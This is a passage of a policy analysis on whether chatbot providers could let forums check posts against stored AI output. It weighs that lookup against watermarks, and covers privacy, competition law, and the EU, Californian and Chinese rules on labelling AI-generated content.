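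A lookup in stored records would raise different objections from a watermark. It wouldn't affect the chatbot's choice of words, but the provider would have to keep private chats and search them on behalf of outsiders. The 2023 survey asked about watermarks, so the loss from a lookup could be smaller or larger. It would probably be largest among businesses that pay for zero data retention, since including them in a lookup would break the terms they chose.

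### What a provider would get out of it

Providers have several reasons to be able to recognise their own text, but most of them don't involve answering anyone else's questions.

A company that trains its next LLM on web pages would like to exclude text that its previous one generated. It may also want to catch competitors who copy its model by training on the model's answers. An LLM trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. That trace would be useful evidence for a company like Anthropic, which has accused Alibaba of such copying. A company can do both with a private key or a private archive, so neither use helps a forum.

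Sharing the answers would bring a provider fewer benefits, and those are mostly inferences, since no provider seems to have published a case for offering lookups to forums. One benefit is tips about abusive customers. If three forums ask about posts that all trace back to one account, the provider has found a spammer without searching. OpenAI's case against the fake African news pages, which began with a lead from Meta, suggests such tips are worth having.

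Lawsuits could give a provider reasons both to keep records and to delete them. If someone sues over a dangerous post and blames a chatbot, a provider with complete records could show that its model never wrote it. Records that go back only 30 days would be little help. But people suing the provider could also obtain the records, as OpenAI learned in the newspapers' copyright case, so a company's lawyers might well prefer not to keep them.

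Some customers want their text to be traceable. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* suggests that a watermark could help a creator explain how a piece was made, or help a business check work from a supplier. Anthropic already lets companies use its detector if they have to verify marks on their own Claude output. Checking text that a customer commissioned or produced raises fewer privacy problems than answering a stranger's question about a forum post.

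Large platforms could put the most pressure on providers to offer lookups. Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, and the posts are worth less as training data if chatbots wrote many of them. Reddit could therefore ask for a lookup as part of such a deal, and both sides would have a reason to agree, but a small baking forum has nothing comparable to offer.

### Effects on smaller companies and competitors

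A small provider would spend less on storing and searching text because it has less of it, but the fixed costs would be harder to cover. A provider would need people to vet the forums that apply, handle disputed matches and respond to legal requests. If two such employees together cost $300,000 a year, that comes to 3 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $30 for one with 10,000. A rule that applied equally to all providers would favour the largest, unless small ones could pay a shared service to do the work.

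Small forums face a similar disadvantage. A volunteer moderator would have to apply to each provider and persuade it that a pseudonymous hobbyist can handle sensitive answers. Reddit could assign staff to this and connect to every provider's API. Forum software companies could apply on behalf of the thousands of forums that use their products, but they would then have to vet the moderators themselves.

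Independent detector companies would lose some business. A forum that could reliably check for ChatGPT's text for free would have less reason to pay for Pangram. But it would still need a detector for text from open-weight models and from providers that hadn't joined, and perhaps for a second opinion. A detector company might also be well placed to run the combined lookup, because it already has the customers and the software. It would then depend on the providers for access, so it might be reluctant to publish unflattering tests of their lookups.

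Forums would have to trust a provider to judge its own output. ArentFox Schiff points out that no one can independently confirm the result of a provider's watermark test. A provider has a reason to deny that its chatbot wrote a post that encouraged a suicide or defamed a politician. It may also be tempted to set the threshold for a match so high that the lookup seldom finds anything, because wrong matches anger customers and nobody notices missed ones.

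Forums could test for this by having a chatbot write 300 replies from ordinary accounts and mixing them in with their real queries. If the provider found 240 of them, its detection rate would be about 80%, give or take 5 points. The test would expose a lookup that was generally too lenient, but not a provider that made an exception for one important client. The waterlog's proofs had the same gap.

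How much rivals could learn from a lookup depends on its design. A yes-or-no answer about a post that is already public reveals almost no text. Search engine records of everything a free chatbot had written would be much more useful to competitors, who could train on millions of good answers without paying for them or opening fraudulent accounts. A lookup would also reveal commercial information, because a large platform could add up its matches to see which chatbots its members used most and how that changed from month to month.

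Providers could avoid the first-mover problem by agreeing to start on the same day, but that agreement might break competition law. The EU and the United States restrict agreements between competitors, and the purpose of this one would be to stop customers from choosing an untraceable chatbot. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers, the providers would be agreeing to add a safeguard, which is quite different from holding one back. But they would also be agreeing not to compete on offering untraceable text, which some users would see as a feature.

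An open technical standard that any provider could adopt, with no commitment about prices or who must join, would probably be much safer. Acting under a scheme organised by a public authority would probably be much safer too. The EU now has such a scheme for watermarks.

### Three laws on marking AI content

The EU, California and China regulate the marking of AI-generated content, but none requires a provider to let the public search its stored text.

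| Law | Covers chatbot text? | Requires a public checker? | Would a lookup in stored records satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Yes | Not for ordinary text, under the code of practice | Probably not on its own |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, for images, video and audio | It sets no duty for text |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | No | No |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a way that software can read, and to make it possible to detect that AI produced or altered them. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), systems already on the market in August were due a four-month grace period, which would have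 ended at the start of December. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. If the member in Lisbon has a chatbot correct her commas, the law doesn't seem to require a mark. But Anthropic's watermark applies to every word Claude chooses, whatever the task. James Padolsey, a developer quoted by Daring Fireball, objects that this discards a distinction the law was meant to preserve.

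The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to the Commission, providers that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply. Other providers have to convince the authorities in each country that their own methods are good enough.

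For images and most other media, the code requires both a watermark and signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to the file. In 2024, OpenAI hoped metadata might work for text too, because a signature can't produce a false positive. But copying text into a forum drops the metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for what it calls free-form text.

The code exempts very short text from the watermark and explicitly requires one only for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many forum replies are shorter than that, and a provider could leave a three-line reply unmarked and still follow the code.

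Signatories must provide a way to check for marks, usually for free, although small providers may charge if the running costs are substantial. For free-form text, signatories may restrict the checker to verified expert users because the results are less reliable. Anthropic doesn't mention forums or their moderators among the organisations that may use its checker. A large platform's safety team could argue that it qualifies as an expert user more easily than a volunteer moderator could.

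The code's drafters also considered stored records. The AI Act's preamble lists "logging methods" among the techniques a provider might use. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that an earlier draft of the code would have let providers rely on logging where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, such as in text. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that logging is an optional extra in the final version and requires a registry. PLMJ's *Informative Note* also describes it as a complementary measure.

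A provider that offered only a lookup would therefore be in a weak position, because its text would arguably be detectable but the text itself would carry no mark. The code allows alternative marking techniques if a provider can prove that they work at least as well. Krishna and colleagues' lookup found reworded text more often than the watermark they tested did, so a provider could argue that a lookup meets that standard. It would still have to persuade the authorities that a database entry counts as a mark, and no authority seems to have ruled on that.

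Article 50(2) also doesn't require anyone to keep outputs, so it wouldn't give providers the legal obligation that Krishna and colleagues hoped might one day justify refusing a user's request to delete a chat.

The code also doesn't give forums one place to send a suspicious post. A study for the European Commission (2026) defined interoperability as whether a single detection approach can feasibly work across providers and technologies. The code phases in its interoperability requirements because most of the necessary standards don't exist yet.

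### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a public lookup, but it doesn't cover text. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to August 2, 2026. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. Each provider must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system created or altered an image, video or audio clip. The tool must accept uploaded files and links, and it must have an API.

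The Act's privacy rules would also suit a text lookup. The tool may report technical details about where the content came from, such as the system that made it, but not personal information about the user. A provider may not keep submitted content longer than it needs to. A legislature could extend the tool to text by adding one word to the definition. But the Act also requires hidden marks in the media it covers, and this would be harder to apply to text because the marks are much less durable in a paragraph than in a photograph.

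China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and cover text. They require a visible label, which can be a notice or symbol in the text or a prominent notice in the interface around it. They also require a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

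Neither label reliably survives copying and pasting. If a chatbot shows its notice beside the answer rather than inside it, a member who copies the answer into a forum leaves the notice behind, and the pasted words have no metadata. The measures deal with this mainly by requiring users to declare AI-generated content when they post it and platforms to check for hidden labels and add a visible notice. The notice has weaker wording if the platform has only the user's declaration or other signs of AI generation.

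Under one provision of the measures, a user can ask a provider for content without a visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must then log who received the content and keep those logs for at least six months. The logs could help the authorities trace a post to a customer, but the measures don't give forums any right to search them. A provider also can't offer a lookup instead of the labels.

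### The case for making everyone do it

If the law required both A and B in the two-provider example to offer a lookup, neither could gain customers by refusing, and each would get the benefit of 4. This is the best argument for the 2023 proposal by Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues to make a working detection tool a condition of release. OpenAI's record supports the argument. The company kept one watermark on hold for years, then introduced another where the law required it and left it off by default elsewhere. Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the EU code's rules for providers.

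The proposal also puts the burden on the companies that create the problem. Volunteers now spend their free time judging posts that took a few seconds to generate, and they have less information about those posts than the provider does.

Open-weight models are the main difficulty, because their developers can't log what other people generate or stop them from removing a watermark. Requiring a reliable detection tool before any release could amount to a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models, but if the law exempted them, bot operators would know which models to use. Even a ban wouldn't affect copies people have already downloaded, or new models from countries without the rule.

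Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the files themselves, which reduces the difficulty because the host can mark or log the output as easily as OpenAI can. A mandate could apply to whoever runs the service, which is roughly how Article 50 works. Slaughter and May explain that its duties apply to AI systems, while developers of stand-alone models can choose whether to follow the code. Such a mandate would still miss hosts beyond the law's reach and people who run models on their own hardware.

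Srinivasan accepts such gaps. He thinks a realistic aim is to make evasion harder so that most AI-generated content is identifiable. He sees watermarks as mainly covering popular models and as having limited use where the stakes are high.

The usefulness of a mandatory lookup depends on whether a forum wants to find all chatbot-written posts or only those from bot accounts. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 machine-written posts, 850 from members who use well-known chatbots and 150 from bot accounts, and the lookup finds 80% of the text from the providers it covers. Once it starts, operators responsible for 100 of the 150 bot posts switch to open-weight models on their own computers, which the lookup doesn't cover. It then finds 680 of the members' posts and 40 of the bots' posts. That is 72% of all the machine-written posts, but the lookup has missed almost three-quarters of the bots' posts,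 and 94% of its matches are members' posts.

Padolsey makes much the same objection to Anthropic's watermark, which he thinks risks concentrating suspicion on ordinary users while being weakest against deliberate deception. The objection is stronger against a mandatory lookup, because providers would also have to keep those users' chats long enough to search them. A mandate limited to watermarks would avoid that storage but miss most short replies. Requiring stored records could cover somewhat shorter posts, but providers would have to hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who have never posted on a forum.
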